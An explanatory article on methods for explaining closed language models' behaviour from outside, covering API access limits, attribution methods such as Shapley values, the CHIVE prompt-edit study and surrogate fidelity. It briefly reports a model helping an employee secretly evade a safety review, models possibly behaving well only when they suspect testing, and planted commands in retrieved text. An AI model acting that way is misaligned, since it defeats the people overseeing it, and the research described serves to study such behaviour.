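# Explaining the behaviour of commercial language models from outside: methods and limits

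## What is hidden, what can be observed and what an explanation is

A large language model is a program that takes in text and produces more text, one small piece at a time. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. The companies behind them (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) sell access to the models but do not publish them. Anyone can type a question and read the answer in a chat product, or use an API, which lets a program send a prompt and receive the output. Nobody outside the company can inspect the calculation that produced the answer, or the text the model learned from, unless the company lets them. Researchers call such a model closed. Anyone can download the numerical parameters of an open-weight model, such as those in the Llama and Qwen families, though its developer may still keep the training data private.

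People want to know why closed models behave as they do. In the European Union, a person harmed by an automated decision may have a legal right to an explanation of it, as Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) note in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. But "explanation" can mean several things. The survey *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023) defines explainability as the ability to present a model's behaviour in terms that humans understand. An explanation can meet this definition without showing which part of the prompt mattered, what the model computed, or where its tendency to behave that way came from. Distinguishing these three questions requires some knowledge of how the models work.

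### From prompt to output

Software first splits the prompt into tokens, short strings that are often a word or part of a word, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The model passes these lists through many layers, each of which transforms them using the model's weights. The weights are numbers, often billions of them, that training has set and that stay the same from one prompt to the next. The intermediate results, called activations, differ with every prompt.

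Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026), in *Surrogate Fidelity*, lay out the arithmetic at the end of this process. The last layer yields a vector z. Every token t in the vocabulary has a vector of its own, u_t, and multiplying the two together gives that token's logit, a raw score. A function called softmax then turns the scores into probabilities:

P(t) = exp(logit_t) / (sum of exp(logit) over the whole vocabulary)

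Taking logarithms gives log P(t) = logit_t − C, where C is the same for every token. Suppose there are only three possible tokens, with logits 3, 2 and 0. Their probabilities are about 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04, and their log-probabilities are about −0.35, −1.35 and −3.35. The first two log-probabilities differ by exactly 1, the same as their logits, because C cancels. An outsider who sees the log-probabilities of just two tokens, say "yes" and "no", can therefore calculate the exact difference between their logits.

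*Beyond Indistinguishability* (Liu, Evans and Xiong, 2026) describes the usual procedure for producing a token. The system divides the logits by a number called the temperature before applying softmax, discards all but the likeliest tokens, rescales the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one, and draws a token at random according to those probabilities. A low temperature exaggerates the differences between probabilities. At 0.5, the three probabilities above become roughly 0.88, 0.12 and 0.002. The top_k setting fixes how many tokens are kept, and top_p keeps the likeliest ones up to a chosen total probability. With top_k at 1, the system always picks the likeliest token. The system then adds the new token to the text and repeats the calculation for the next one.

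Because models sample their output at random, the same prompt can get different answers on different runs, so a single answer is weak evidence of what the model usually does. Most leading models generate working text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer, and providers now tend to show users only a summary of it, or none of it.

### What training puts into the weights

In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues text fluently but follows instructions badly because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, the pretraining text contains few examples of an instruction followed by a good response. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, a smaller round of training on prompts paired with suitable answers.

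Developers then use reinforcement learning, which adjusts the weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict those preferences and use its output as the scores. Developers also use automatic scores for tasks such as mathematics and programming, where software can check the result.

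All these stages change the same weights, and the finished model has no label showing whether a given habit came from a web forum, a fine-tuning example or a rater's preference.

### Levels of access

What an outsider can find out depends on what the developer lets them see. Casper and colleagues borrow the terms black-box, grey-box and white-box from software testing and add a separate category for information about how a company built and deployed a system.

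| Access | What the outsider gets | What it makes possible |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Sends inputs, sees outputs | Test sets, hand-written attacks, automated searches that use only outputs |
| Grey-box | Some internal information, such as token probabilities or certain activations | The above, plus whatever the extra signal supports |
| White-box | Weights, activations, gradients, the ability to fine-tune | Study of internal mechanisms, gradient-based attacks, searches for dormant abilities |
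| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details, internal test results | Tracing problems to data or methods, better-aimed tests |

Gradients measure how the output would change if the weights or inputs changed slightly. Casper and colleagues use the term "de facto white-box access" for an arrangement in which an auditor can run any analysis on the model but cannot copy its weights.

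Outside-the-box access is separate from the levels of access to the model itself. A researcher with every training document still needs the model to run tests, and downloading an open-weight model may reveal nothing about its data. Papers also differ on where black-box access ends and grey-box access begins. Casper and colleagues count token probabilities as grey-box information, while Chlenski and colleagues describe APIs that return log-probabilities as black boxes. Here, black-box means access to inputs and outputs only. Most researchers get only this access, which Casper and colleagues argue is too little for a rigorous audit.

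### What commercial APIs return

Commercial APIs used to offer more than text. According to a comparison by Liu and colleagues, OpenAI's API returned the probabilities of up to 20 tokens at each step for GPT-4 and let developers control the sampling. Google had a similar feature for Gemini, and its guide *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* explains how to request between 1 and 20 alternative tokens per step.

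Much of this is no longer available. Chlenski and colleagues left the Claude and GPT-5 families out of their experiments on the grounds that neither gives users any log-probabilities. This is not quite true of GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user reported getting some from GPT-5.1, though the series usually returned an error message that the feature is "not supported with reasoning models".

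The same restriction applies to GPT-6. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove temperature, top_p and log-probability settings from a request unless they set the reasoning effort to "none", which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol do not allow. GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna do allow it, so an outsider can apparently still get log-probabilities from them with reasoning switched off, although a model may behave differently without its reasoning.

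Google removed log-probabilities from the Gemini 3 generation, the one before the current Gemini 4. When a developer, J_Kvt, asked about this on Google's forum in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, the reply was that the removal is intended. In July 2026 Google also deprecated temperature, top_p and top_k.

Anthropic has narrowed its sampling controls in stages. According to its *Release Notes*, Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, rejected requests that set both temperature and top_p. Opus 4.7, which Kim's *Claude Opus 4.7* dates to April 16, 2026, rejected changes to either setting or to top_k, and Anthropic kept that rule for Opus 5. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* tells developers to omit all three for the newer Fable 5.2. That model also rejects prefilling, in which a developer writes the first words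 of the answer and the model continues. Developers once used prefilling to force a plain yes or no. These details go out of date quickly. Liu and colleagues, also writing in 2026, list Claude as allowing control over sampling and Gemini as returning twenty probabilities.

Without log-probabilities, a researcher has to estimate the probability of an answer by asking the same question many times. If the true probability of a "no" is p, the estimate from n runs has a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n). For p = 0.5, the standard error is 5 percentage points with 100 runs, and reducing it to half a point takes 10,000 runs. At Fable 5.2's listed price of $40 per million output tokens, 10,000 answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $400 for one version of one prompt.

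Restoring log-probabilities would only partly fix this. When a model reasons first, the probability attached to its final "no" depends on the particular chain of thought it has just generated. The overall chance of a "no" is an average over all the chains it might have generated:

P(no | prompt) = sum over chains c of P(c | prompt) × P(no | prompt, c)

A model might reason to "no" in half its runs and "yes" in the other half, giving the last token a high probability every time. Researchers would have to run the prompt repeatedly to see this split, even if they had the log-probabilities.

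### Three explanations of one piece of advice

In an invented example, a bank's app includes an assistant that runs on a closed model. A customer writes that she owns a bakery, earns £2,800 a month, missed a credit card payment last year and wants to borrow £15,000 for a second oven. The assistant advises against the loan. Why did it give that advice?

An input explanation identifies the part of the prompt that caused the answer. The evidence comes from counterfactuals, which are changed versions of the prompt. A researcher could delete the sentence about the missed payment, change nothing else, and run each version 100 times. If the assistant advises against the loan in 90 runs with the sentence and 20 without it, the sentence made a large difference, at least in this prompt. The difference of 70 percentage points is an attribution, a score for how much one part of the input contributed.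 Black-box access is enough for this if the researcher can change the relevant text. The bank has probably added standing instructions that the customer never sees, and those could matter more than anything she wrote.

A mechanism explanation describes the computation that led from the prompt to the advice. The model may have worked out the monthly repayments and compared them with her income and her record, or the words "missed payment" may have triggered a general pattern for financial trouble that led to cautious advice whatever the figures were. Deleting the sentence about the missed payment might give the same result in both cases, which is why Chlenski and colleagues caution that an attribution is "not a complete internal mechanism". Telling the two apart requires white-box access, because a researcher would have to record the activations, find the ones that seem to represent the repayment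 figure or the general pattern, change them partway through the calculation and check whether the advice changes too.

A training explanation identifies what in the data or the rewards gave the model this tendency. For example, raters may have marked down answers that encouraged borrowing, the pretraining text may have contained many warnings about debt, or the bank may have commissioned its own fine-tuning. Useful evidence would include the training examples, the raters' instructions and scores, and copies of the model saved before and after each training stage, which would show when the tendency appeared. The most convincing test would be to retrain the model without the suspected data and see whether the tendency disappears. Nearly all of this requires outside-the-box access, and retraining a large model is expensive even for its developer.

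Answering one of these questions leaves the others mostly open. We could know that the raters preferred caution without knowing which computation the model ended up with, or whether the customer's missed payment counted against her. Arguments about why a model did something often go wrong because they use evidence for one kind of explanation to support another.

### Telling a correct explanation from a plausible one

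Suppose the customer asks the assistant for its reasons, and it replies that her missed payment made the loan too risky. That reply is more text from the same process that produced the advice. It is faithful to the extent that it reflects what drove the advice. Casper and colleagues cite a similar standard from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which calls an explanation accurate if it "correctly reflects the reason for generating the output" or the system's process. If the assistant would have given the same advice had she never missed a payment, its reply is probably unfaithful, even if it sounds sensible.

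Counterfactual simulatability, the degree to which an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on changed inputs, is easier to measure from outside. Someone who has read the assistant's reply would expect better odds for a customer with no missed payments, and the same odds if the customer were a florist instead of a baker. A researcher can run those cases and count how often the predictions are correct, ideally comparing them with predictions from people who never saw the explanation.

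An explanation can predict a model's behaviour well without correctly identifying its cause. If the model responds to any mention of money trouble, the explanation "missed payments" will still predict its behaviour well as long as the test cases contain no other kind of money trouble. An explanation such as "I weighed the overall risk" might also be true but no use for predicting anything.

Faithfulness is harder to establish because it requires comparing the explanation with the true cause of the behaviour, which hardly anyone knows for a closed model. With an open-weight model, researchers can create a known cause by training in a habit, such as advising florists against loans, and then check whether an explanation method finds it. Outsiders usually cannot do this to a commercial model in the form its customers use. The developer is better placed, but still has only the weights and no readable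 account of the computation.

Outsiders also can't be sure which part of the system they are explaining. Casper and colleagues point out that black-box access does not let an auditor study input and output filters separately from the rest of the system, so the advice against the loan might come from a filter that replaced the model's first answer. The model can also change. Since October 8, 2026, Google has automatically sent requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Casper and colleagues also worry that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

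An explanation that fits every answer so far may therefore be one of several that do. Outsiders can look for prompts where these explanations predict different answers. In the loan case, a researcher could keep the missed payment and raise the customer's income to £28,000 a month. The model's advice should soften if it is comparing repayments with income, but stay about the same if it is reacting to any sign of financial trouble. Either result would count against one explanation without proving the other, since a third computation that nobody has thought of might have produced the same answers.

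## Changing the prompt and measuring the effect

Deleting the sentence about the missed payment and asking for loan advice again is an example of leave-one-out, the simplest way to find out which part of a prompt mattered. A researcher divides the prompt into parts, which can be words, sentences or whole documents. She removes one part, measures how much less likely the original answer becomes, puts the part back and moves on to the next. If v is the probability of the answer, the score for part i is:

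score(i) = v(full prompt) − v(full prompt without part i)

The missed payment scores 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7.

Changing the prompt is particularly useful when software has added text that the user never saw. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google's AI Overviews feature once suggested adding glue to pizza sauce because a search had put a joke from Reddit into the model's prompt. Removing the retrieved texts one at a time would probably have identified the joke as the cause, as long as no other text also recommended glue.

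### Sharing credit between sentences

Leave-one-out gives misleading scores when the prompt repeats itself. Suppose a prompt contains two sentences, A and B, and a certain answer has a probability of 0.1 with neither sentence and 0.9 with A, B or both. Deleting only A leaves the probability at 0.9, so A scores 0.9 − 0.9 = 0. B scores 0 for the same reason, even though deleting both would cut the probability by 0.8.

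Leave-one-out can miss a command planted by an attacker when another text supports the same answer. In an example from Wang and colleagues, someone asks when the second season of the series *Andor* comes out. One retrieved text gives the correct date, and another is a planted command to output that same date. Deleting either text hardly changes the answer, because the other still supplies the date.

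Shapley values give credit to two sentences that have the same effect, even when removing either one alone changes nothing. They come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players, and *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made them a standard way to explain machine-learning models. The method starts with an empty prompt, adds the parts one by one, and credits each part with the resulting change in the output's probability. This credit depends on the order, so a part's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. If a prompt consists of sentences A and B, and either one is enough to raise the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, the sentence added first gets 0.8 and the other gets 0. Each sentence's Shapley value is therefore (0.8 + 0) / 2 = 0.4, and the two values add up to the full difference of 0.8.

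For n parts the formula is:

Shapley(i) = sum over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S and i) − v(S) ]

Here |S| is the number of parts in S, and the fraction is the share of all orders in which exactly those parts come before i. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a similar case in which three AI agents all give the same perfect answer, worth 14 points. Leave-one-out gives each agent 0, while each agent's Shapley value is 14/3, or about 4.7.

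Lundberg and Lee proved that, among explanations that give each part of the input one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The numbers must add up to the model's actual output, an absent part must get zero, and a part's number must not fall if the model changes so that the part contributes at least as much as before, whichever other parts are present.

But Shapley values can be the same whether the model needs both sentences or only one of them. Suppose the question is whether Alice is taller than Charlie, and the prompt states that Alice is taller than Bob and that Bob is taller than Charlie. The model needs both sentences. Say the right answer has a probability of 0.9 with both and 0.1 otherwise. Whichever sentence is added second produces the whole increase of 0.8, so each has a Shapley value of 0.4, just as when either sentence was enough. Yet deleting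 one sentence here would stop the model from giving the answer, while in the earlier case you would have to delete both. The probabilities for the four versions of the prompt show this difference, so they are worth reporting along with the Shapley values.

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, in which the researcher deletes many random sets of words from the input, records the output each time, and fits a linear equation that predicts the output from which words were present. Versions closer to the original get more weight in the fit, and each word's coefficient is its attribution. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy. In the post they examined, the classifier was relying on words such as "Posting" and "Host", a flaw that the accuracy figure alone would not have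 revealed. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

A linear equation can fit badly, though. If all four versions of the A and B prompt count equally, the best fit gives each sentence 0.4 and predicts a probability of 0.3 with neither sentence, 0.7 with one and 1.1 with both, which is impossible. If versions near the full prompt count much more, both scores shrink towards 0, as in leave-one-out. The result therefore depends partly on the weighting the researcher chose. Lundberg and Lee worked out the weights that make the fit produce Shapley values.

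### The number of queries

Leave-one-out on a 20-sentence prompt requires 21 versions of the prompt, counting the original. Exact Shapley values require every combination of sentences, or 2²⁰ (1,048,576) versions. At Claude Fable 5.2's output price, running each version 100 times with 1,000-token answers costs $84 for leave-one-out and about $4.2 million for exact Shapley values.

In practice, researchers sample only some of the orders. The blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* puts the minimum for Shapley values at a couple of hundred calls, but that figure is for explaining a single token whose log-probability the API returns. Without log-probabilities, an outsider who can't afford to repeat every call many times can record only whether the most likely answer changed, and will miss any smaller shift.

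Searching in groups can greatly reduce the number of scores needed. To find the five most important of 200 texts, Wang and colleagues would form ten groups of 20, score each group, keep the best five, split those in half and repeat until each group held one text. That takes roughly 60 scores instead of 200. In one test, their method found 89% of the malicious texts that an attack had planted. In *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) proved that the number of model evaluations need not grow with the length of the prompt if complicated interactions between its parts have little effect. However, their algorithm uses gradients, so outsiders can't run it on a closed model. Another way to reduce calls is to compute the attributions on a smaller open model, as Picov and Goru (2026) do in *RoPE-LIME*.

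### What to put in the gap

Deletion can also leave a prompt that no user would write. The model has probably seen few such texts in training, so it may be reacting to the broken English. Zhao and colleagues warn of this and of the opposite problem, in which a model stays confident when the remaining words no longer make sense. In one of their examples, deleting the word "did" from a question made the model more confident of its answer.

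*Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* (Goethals, Provost and Sedoc, 2026) replaces words in the prompt with underscores to mark that something is missing. Cheng, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) built LLM Analyzer, an interactive system that generates altered prompts that still read fluently. A researcher can also swap one place name for another.

However, replacing a sentence measures a different effect from deleting it. Deleting the bakery owner's missed payment tests how the model responds with no information about her record, while replacing it with "I have never missed a payment" tests how it responds when told that her record is good. The advice may soften much more in the second test. Neither result is the "true" effect of the original sentence, because an effect is always relative to some alternative.

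### Deciding whether the answer has changed

Counting how often the model gives the same answer is easy when the answer is yes or no, but with a page of text the researcher has to decide what counts as the same. One option is to measure the log-probability of the original text, word for word, under the edited prompt. But *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) points out that this probability also drops when the edited prompt leads the model to express the same idea in different words.

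In *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) compare the meanings of a model's answers. They sample a batch of answers to the original prompt and another batch after replacing one word with a similar word. A separate program turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The researchers then test whether answers from different batches differ more than answers within the same batch, which already differ by chance.

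Goethals and colleagues use a classifier to look for one chosen property, such as negative sentiment. When they asked GPT-2 for a "horrible short story about a dog" 100 times, the stories were negative on average. Removing "horrible" made the average positive, though many stories were still negative. Their algorithm masks each part of the prompt alone, then pairs and larger sets, to find the smallest sets whose masking pushes the score past a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, it would find the pair A and B that leave-one-out missed. Such pairs seem to be common. In tests on two small open-weight models, with whole sentences as the parts, the algorithm had to mask just over two sentences on average to shift the sentiment.

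### CHIVE's four steps

These methods all need someone to choose a behaviour to explain. In *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), Karvonen, Ong and colleagues at Anthropic and its fellowship programme also automated that choice, along with thinking up possible causes and writing edits to test them. Their system is called CHIVE, for Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits.

CHIVE first samples 30 responses from a model to each of several thousand prompts, most of them from real conversations in a public dataset called WildChat. Another model, Claude Opus 4.6, then reads each prompt with its responses and rates how unexpected the behaviour is. It keeps only behaviour that occurs in at least 30% of the responses, and writes a yes-or-no question for recognising it in a single response, such as whether the response misstates a function's range.

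In the third step, an agent running on Opus makes 5 to 15 edits to the prompt, each to test a possible cause, and samples 30 new responses after each edit. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answers the yes-or-no question for every response. The wording of the question stays fixed because an investigator who could redefine the behaviour after seeing the responses could make almost any edit look successful. A judge model then reads the whole record and scores how well the experiments support the proposed explanation. For the evaluation data, the researchers kept investigations that averaged at least 8 out of 10 over five such scores.

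### A misread function

One prompt asked Gemma-3-27B, an open-weight model from Google, to explain an animation script. The script contained a function called randomNum, which takes two numbers named max and min and returns:

Math.floor(Math.random() * max) + min

Math.random() gives a number from 0 up to but not including 1. For randomNum(10, 2), multiplying by 10 and rounding down gives a whole number from 0 to 9, and adding 2 gives 2 to 11. Gemma gave the range as 2 to 9, and made this kind of error in 26 of 30 responses. When the agent renamed the parameters a and b and changed nothing else, only 1 response in 30 had the error.

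Karvonen and colleagues do not give margins of error for these rates. By a standard formula, the 95% Wilson intervals are roughly 70% to 95% for the original prompt and 1% to 17% for the renamed one. The drop is 83 points, with an interval of about 62 to 92. Picking the most striking of a dozen edits tends to exaggerate an effect, but it could hardly create one this large.

The agent's other edits narrow down the cause:

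| Version of the prompt | Responses with the error |
|---|---|
| Original, with max and min | 87% |
| Renamed upper and lower | 57% |
| Renamed range and offset | 20% |
| Renamed a and min | 17% |
| Renamed multiplier and offset | 10% |
| Renamed max and offset | 7% |
| Renamed a and b | 3% |
| Function shown without the rest of the script | 93% |
| Comment added to explain what the parameters do | 73% |
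| Request added to find bugs | 43% |

Neither name has much effect alone, as in the example of Alice and Charlie, where the model needs both sentences. If a, b and offset are treated as equally neutral names, the Shapley values are 37 points for max and 47 for min. Nearly all of the error disappears when only one of the two names is kept, though someone who saw only the Shapley values might conclude that about half would remain.

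The agent also seems to have interpreted one result in the table too neatly. It considered whether Gemma was avoiding mention of a bug to stay helpful, and marked that idea "refuted" because the error persisted when the prompt asked for bugs. But the request halved the error rate, and a drop of 44 points needs an explanation. Perhaps the request made Gemma read the code more carefully, which would fit the agent's main explanation. Karvonen and colleagues expect many of the written explanations to be partly wrong or incomplete, and they use only the measured rates as ground truth.

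### Thresholds and costs

To build a test from these investigations, the researchers turned individual edits into claims that the edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. They labelled a claim true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and dropped the claims in between.

The gap is wide because the measurements are noisy. With 30 responses per version, the standard error of a difference between two rates near 50% is about 13 points. A measured change of 15 points could easily be chance, while a change of 50 almost certainly isn't. But the rule also excludes partial causes such as the request to find bugs, which has a 44-point effect and would count as neither true nor false.

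An investigation for the test cost about $1.90, made up of $0.20 for screening, $0.96 for the agent's experiments and $0.75 for verification. A cheaper version with fewer experiments and 10 responses per edit cost about $0.90. Neither figure includes the cost of generating responses from the model under study, which the researchers ran on their own servers.

### Tools that read activations

The researchers then asked whether tools that look inside a model help anyone predict what an edit will do. They gave a predictor, usually Claude Opus 4.8, the original conversation and one claim, and asked for the probability that the claim was true. Some predictors could also make up to five calls to one of three tools:

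- An activation oracle is a model trained to answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder produces a written description of an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder breaks an activation into a small number of features, each with a label.

They scored the predictors by AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. On 1,294 claims about Gemma, the results were:

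| What the predictor had | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation only | 0.814 | 0.819 | 0.793 |
| With activation oracle | 0.810 | 0.810 | 0.784 |
| With natural-language autoencoder | 0.808 | 0.812 | 0.654 |
| With sparse autoencoder | 0.812 | 0.809 | 0.746 |

No tool improved any predictor's score, and two made Gemini noticeably worse. The result was the same for a second model, Qwen3-8B, with different numbers of tool calls, and when Claude Fable 5 searched overnight for better ways to use the tools.

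The output of the interpretability tools did affect the predictors' estimates. In one case, Gemma had to fill in a Twitch channel for a user who hadn't named one. It chose "xqc", the default value of an unrelated tool described in the same prompt, and changing that default eliminated the behaviour. From the conversation alone, the predictor gave a 56% chance that the change would have this effect. It lowered its estimate to 32% after the natural-language autoencoder returned descriptions of famous streamers, of whom xqc is one.

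More often, the tools described both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour without connecting them. The descriptions the predictor selected from the natural-language autoencoder stated the causal link for only 3 of 479 true claims. In earlier studies, the same kinds of tools had helped researchers find habits that others had deliberately trained into a model. Those habits are easier to spot because they tend to appear in the activations as ideas that are not in the prompt.

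This result supports only limited conclusions. The tools could only read activations, so it does not cover methods that intervene inside the model. Karvonen and colleagues ruled out changing activations because that would come close to running the experiment instead of predicting it. Filters also removed vague explanations, edits that changed several things at once and results that a second attempt failed to reproduce, cutting the Gemma set from 4,433 claims to 1,294. The tools gave no benefit on the full set either, but every claim in it still concerned behaviour that a prompt edit could test.

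Samuel Marks, one of the authors, makes this last point in a comment on the forum post *Evaluating Explanations of LLM Behavior In The Wild with Counterfactual Experiments*. He expects the tools to be most useful where behavioural tests are hard to run. For example, a model might refrain from harming someone only because it suspects it is being tested, and researchers would struggle to build a convincing scenario in which it had a real chance to kill. Anthropic uses such tools to examine similar questions in its reports on new models. Karvonen and colleagues now advise treating causal claims based on these tools as only "suggestive evidence".

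### Doing the same with a closed model

The models that CHIVE investigated were all open-weight, but the edits require only prompts and outputs, so an outsider could run the same four steps on Claude or GPT-6 through an API. She would not have the activation tools, but this evidence suggests she would lose little without them, at least for questions about which part of the prompt mattered. She can also run an edit and observe its effect, which is better than predicting it.

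Testing fifteen edits plus the original prompt, at 30 responses each, would take 480 responses. With CHIVE's cap of 500 tokens per response, that is up to 240,000 output tokens, or $9.60 at Fable 5.2's price. This is about five times what the researchers paid for everything else in an investigation, and it excludes the cost of prompts that screening would reject. Reasoning would add to the cost. The main CHIVE experiments ran with reasoning switched off, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow.

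A researcher should alternate between the original and edited prompts, so that she doesn't mistake an update to the model for the effect of her edit.

A chat product is harder to study than an API because users can't edit the standing instructions. In one CHIVE investigation, a model helped an employee secretly get around a safety review, and the investigating agent traced this to a line in the instructions telling the model to be "direct, honest, and bold". If a chat product's instructions included that line, a user could reword her messages many times without finding the cause.

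### Causes that prompt edits cannot reach

CHIVE's explanation of the randomNum error is that Gemma "over-indexes on the parameter names". The experiments show that the names affect the answer, but not how. According to the agent's report, Gemma usually traced the arithmetic correctly, step by step, and then misstated the range in its summary. The names might have triggered a memorised phrase about numbers "between min and max", or Gemma might have computed both ranges and chosen the wrong one. Either process would produce the same error rates. Karvonen and colleagues state in a footnote that their explanations cover neither the model's internal computation nor the training data behind a behaviour.

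The error may have come from the training data, since most code with parameters called max and min probably does return numbers between them. Training data might also explain a result from another investigation, in which Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb* in all 30 responses when that show came first, but in only 4 of 30 when it came last. A commenter on the forum post suggested that lists of shows in the training data mostly start with the best one. This may well be right, but testing it would require looking at the data or training a model on different lists, rather than reordering the list again.

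Prompt edits can also miss a cause because nobody thought to test it. The agent tries at most 15 edits, but a long prompt has far more features that might matter, even before counting combinations. Karvonen and colleagues think that a leading model will rarely need more than 10 to 100 guesses to get the cause of a strange behaviour approximately right. They took four published cases in which an interpretability tool had suggested the cause, described only the behaviour to two older Claude models, and asked for five guesses. In every case, the cause was among the first three guesses at least 60% of the time. But somebody had already found all of these causes, so the results are weak evidence about behaviour that nobody has yet explained.

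## Using an open model to explain a closed one

A researcher who wants to know how Gemma misread the randomNum function can download its weights and examine its internal workings. Outsiders can't do this with GPT-6 or Claude, but they can study an open-weight model that gives similar answers, called a surrogate, and hope the findings also apply to the closed model. Surrogates can also save money, since running LIME's many queries on a small open model costs very little.

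Two models may give the same answer for different reasons. An open model might also advise the bakery owner against her loan, but because of the amount she wants rather than the missed payment. Anyone who used it to explain the bank's assistant would then attribute the assistant's advice to the wrong sentence. Chlenski and colleagues at Meta tried to measure how often this happens.

### What two log-probabilities reveal

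Comparing an open model with a closed one requires a number that both provide. Suppose the model must answer a question with "true" or "false". As in the earlier example with three tokens, subtracting one answer's log-probability from the other's leaves the difference between their logits. Each logit is the product of z, the model's last internal state, and the token's own vector u, so:

log P(true) − log P(false) = z · u_true − z · u_false = z · (u_true − u_false)

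This difference is the log-odds, ℓ. If v = u_true − u_false, then ℓ = z · v, which is the projection of z onto the direction v multiplied by the length of v, a constant for a given model and pair of answers. An outsider who knows neither z nor v can therefore use two log-probabilities from an API to measure the closed model's last internal state along one direction.

In a toy model with two-number states, let z = (2, 1), u_true = (1, 1) and u_false = (1, 0). The logits are 3 and 2, v is (0, 1), and the log-odds are 1. Suppose deleting a sentence changes z to (5, 1). The logits become 6 and 5, and the log-odds are still 1. The internal state has moved a long way, but at right angles to v, so the outsider sees no change in the log-odds.

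A sentence's leave-one-out attribution is the drop in log-odds when the researcher deletes it. If Δz is the resulting change in z, then:

Δℓ = Δz · v = (length of Δz) × (length of v) × cos(angle between Δz and v)

The attribution therefore depends on how far the deletion moves the internal state and whether that movement is towards one of the two answers.

### Measuring fidelity

Chlenski and colleagues use these quantities to define how well a surrogate S represents a target T:

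- Prediction fidelity = r²(ℓ_S, ℓ_T)
- Attribution fidelity = r²(Δℓ_S, Δℓ_T)
- Cross-level fidelity = r²(α_S, Δℓ_T)

Prediction fidelity compares the two models' log-odds across many prompts, and attribution fidelity compares their attributions across many deletions. In the last formula, α is a score based on attention, the part of a language model that sets how much each earlier token contributes to the calculation at a given position. Cross-level fidelity therefore tests whether looking inside the open model reveals which sentences affect the closed model's output.

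The squared correlation, r², is the share of the variation in one set of numbers that a straight-line function of the other accounts for. It does not depend on scale, which is useful because GPT-4.1's log-odds can exceed 30 while those of a small Llama model stay below 10. If the target's internal states were a linear transformation of the surrogate's, and the transformation also matched their "true" and "false" directions, r² would be 1. A low r² rules out that correspondence but not looser ones.

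### Eleven models and 27,516 deletions

The main test used BoolQ, a benchmark in which each prompt contains a passage and a true-or-false question about it. The researchers split 3,270 of these prompts into sentences, including the instructions and the question as well as the passage, and deleted one sentence at a time, making 27,516 deletions in total. They repeated the test on three other benchmarks: ANLI, which asks whether one statement follows from another; WinoGrande, which asks which of two words fits a gap; and RACE, a multiple-choice reading test.

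The eleven models were four Qwen 2.5 models, four Llamas, OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The team ran the Qwen models and the smallest Llama on its own hardware. It reached the other six through APIs and counted them as closed, but three of those are large Llamas whose weights anyone can download, so half of the 30 "open–closed" pairs have a target that isn't really closed. In a later part of the study, the Llamas were mostly a little easier to match than the GPT models, so the medians may slightly overstate how well open models match closed ones.

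Across open–closed pairs on BoolQ, median prediction fidelity was 0.67 and median attribution fidelity was 0.40. Attribution fidelity ranged from 0.03 to 0.56, so the best surrogate accounted for a little over half of the variation in its target's attributions. Deleting single words instead of sentences reduced median attribution fidelity to 0.13. On WinoGrande, where agreement between models was lower overall, the open–closed medians were 0.20 for predictions and 0.13 for attributions.

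Randomness in the closed models explains very little of this. When the researchers ran GPT-4o repeatedly, its attributions were consistent enough that a perfect open surrogate could have scored about 0.95. Some of the agreement also doesn't depend on what the sentences say. For example, deleting the question pushes both models away from whatever answer they gave. To measure this kind of agreement, the researchers shuffled one model's attributions among sentences with the same role and position, in prompts where each model gave the same answers. Over all pairs of models, median agreement fell from 0.45 to 0.18. With passage sentences alone, it was only 0.02 after shuffling, while the unshuffled figure for open–closed pairs was 0.37. The models do agree about the evidence to some extent, but not nearly enough for us to treat them as interchangeable.

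### Agreeing on the answer

The gap between 0.67 and 0.40 may not show that models agree on answers more than on reasons, because much of the prediction figure comes from both models knowing the right answer. Chlenski and colleagues are more cautious for this reason in the latest version of their paper. In their earlier abstract for the machine-learning conference ICML, they wrote that prediction fidelity "substantially overstates" how alike the models' behaviour is.

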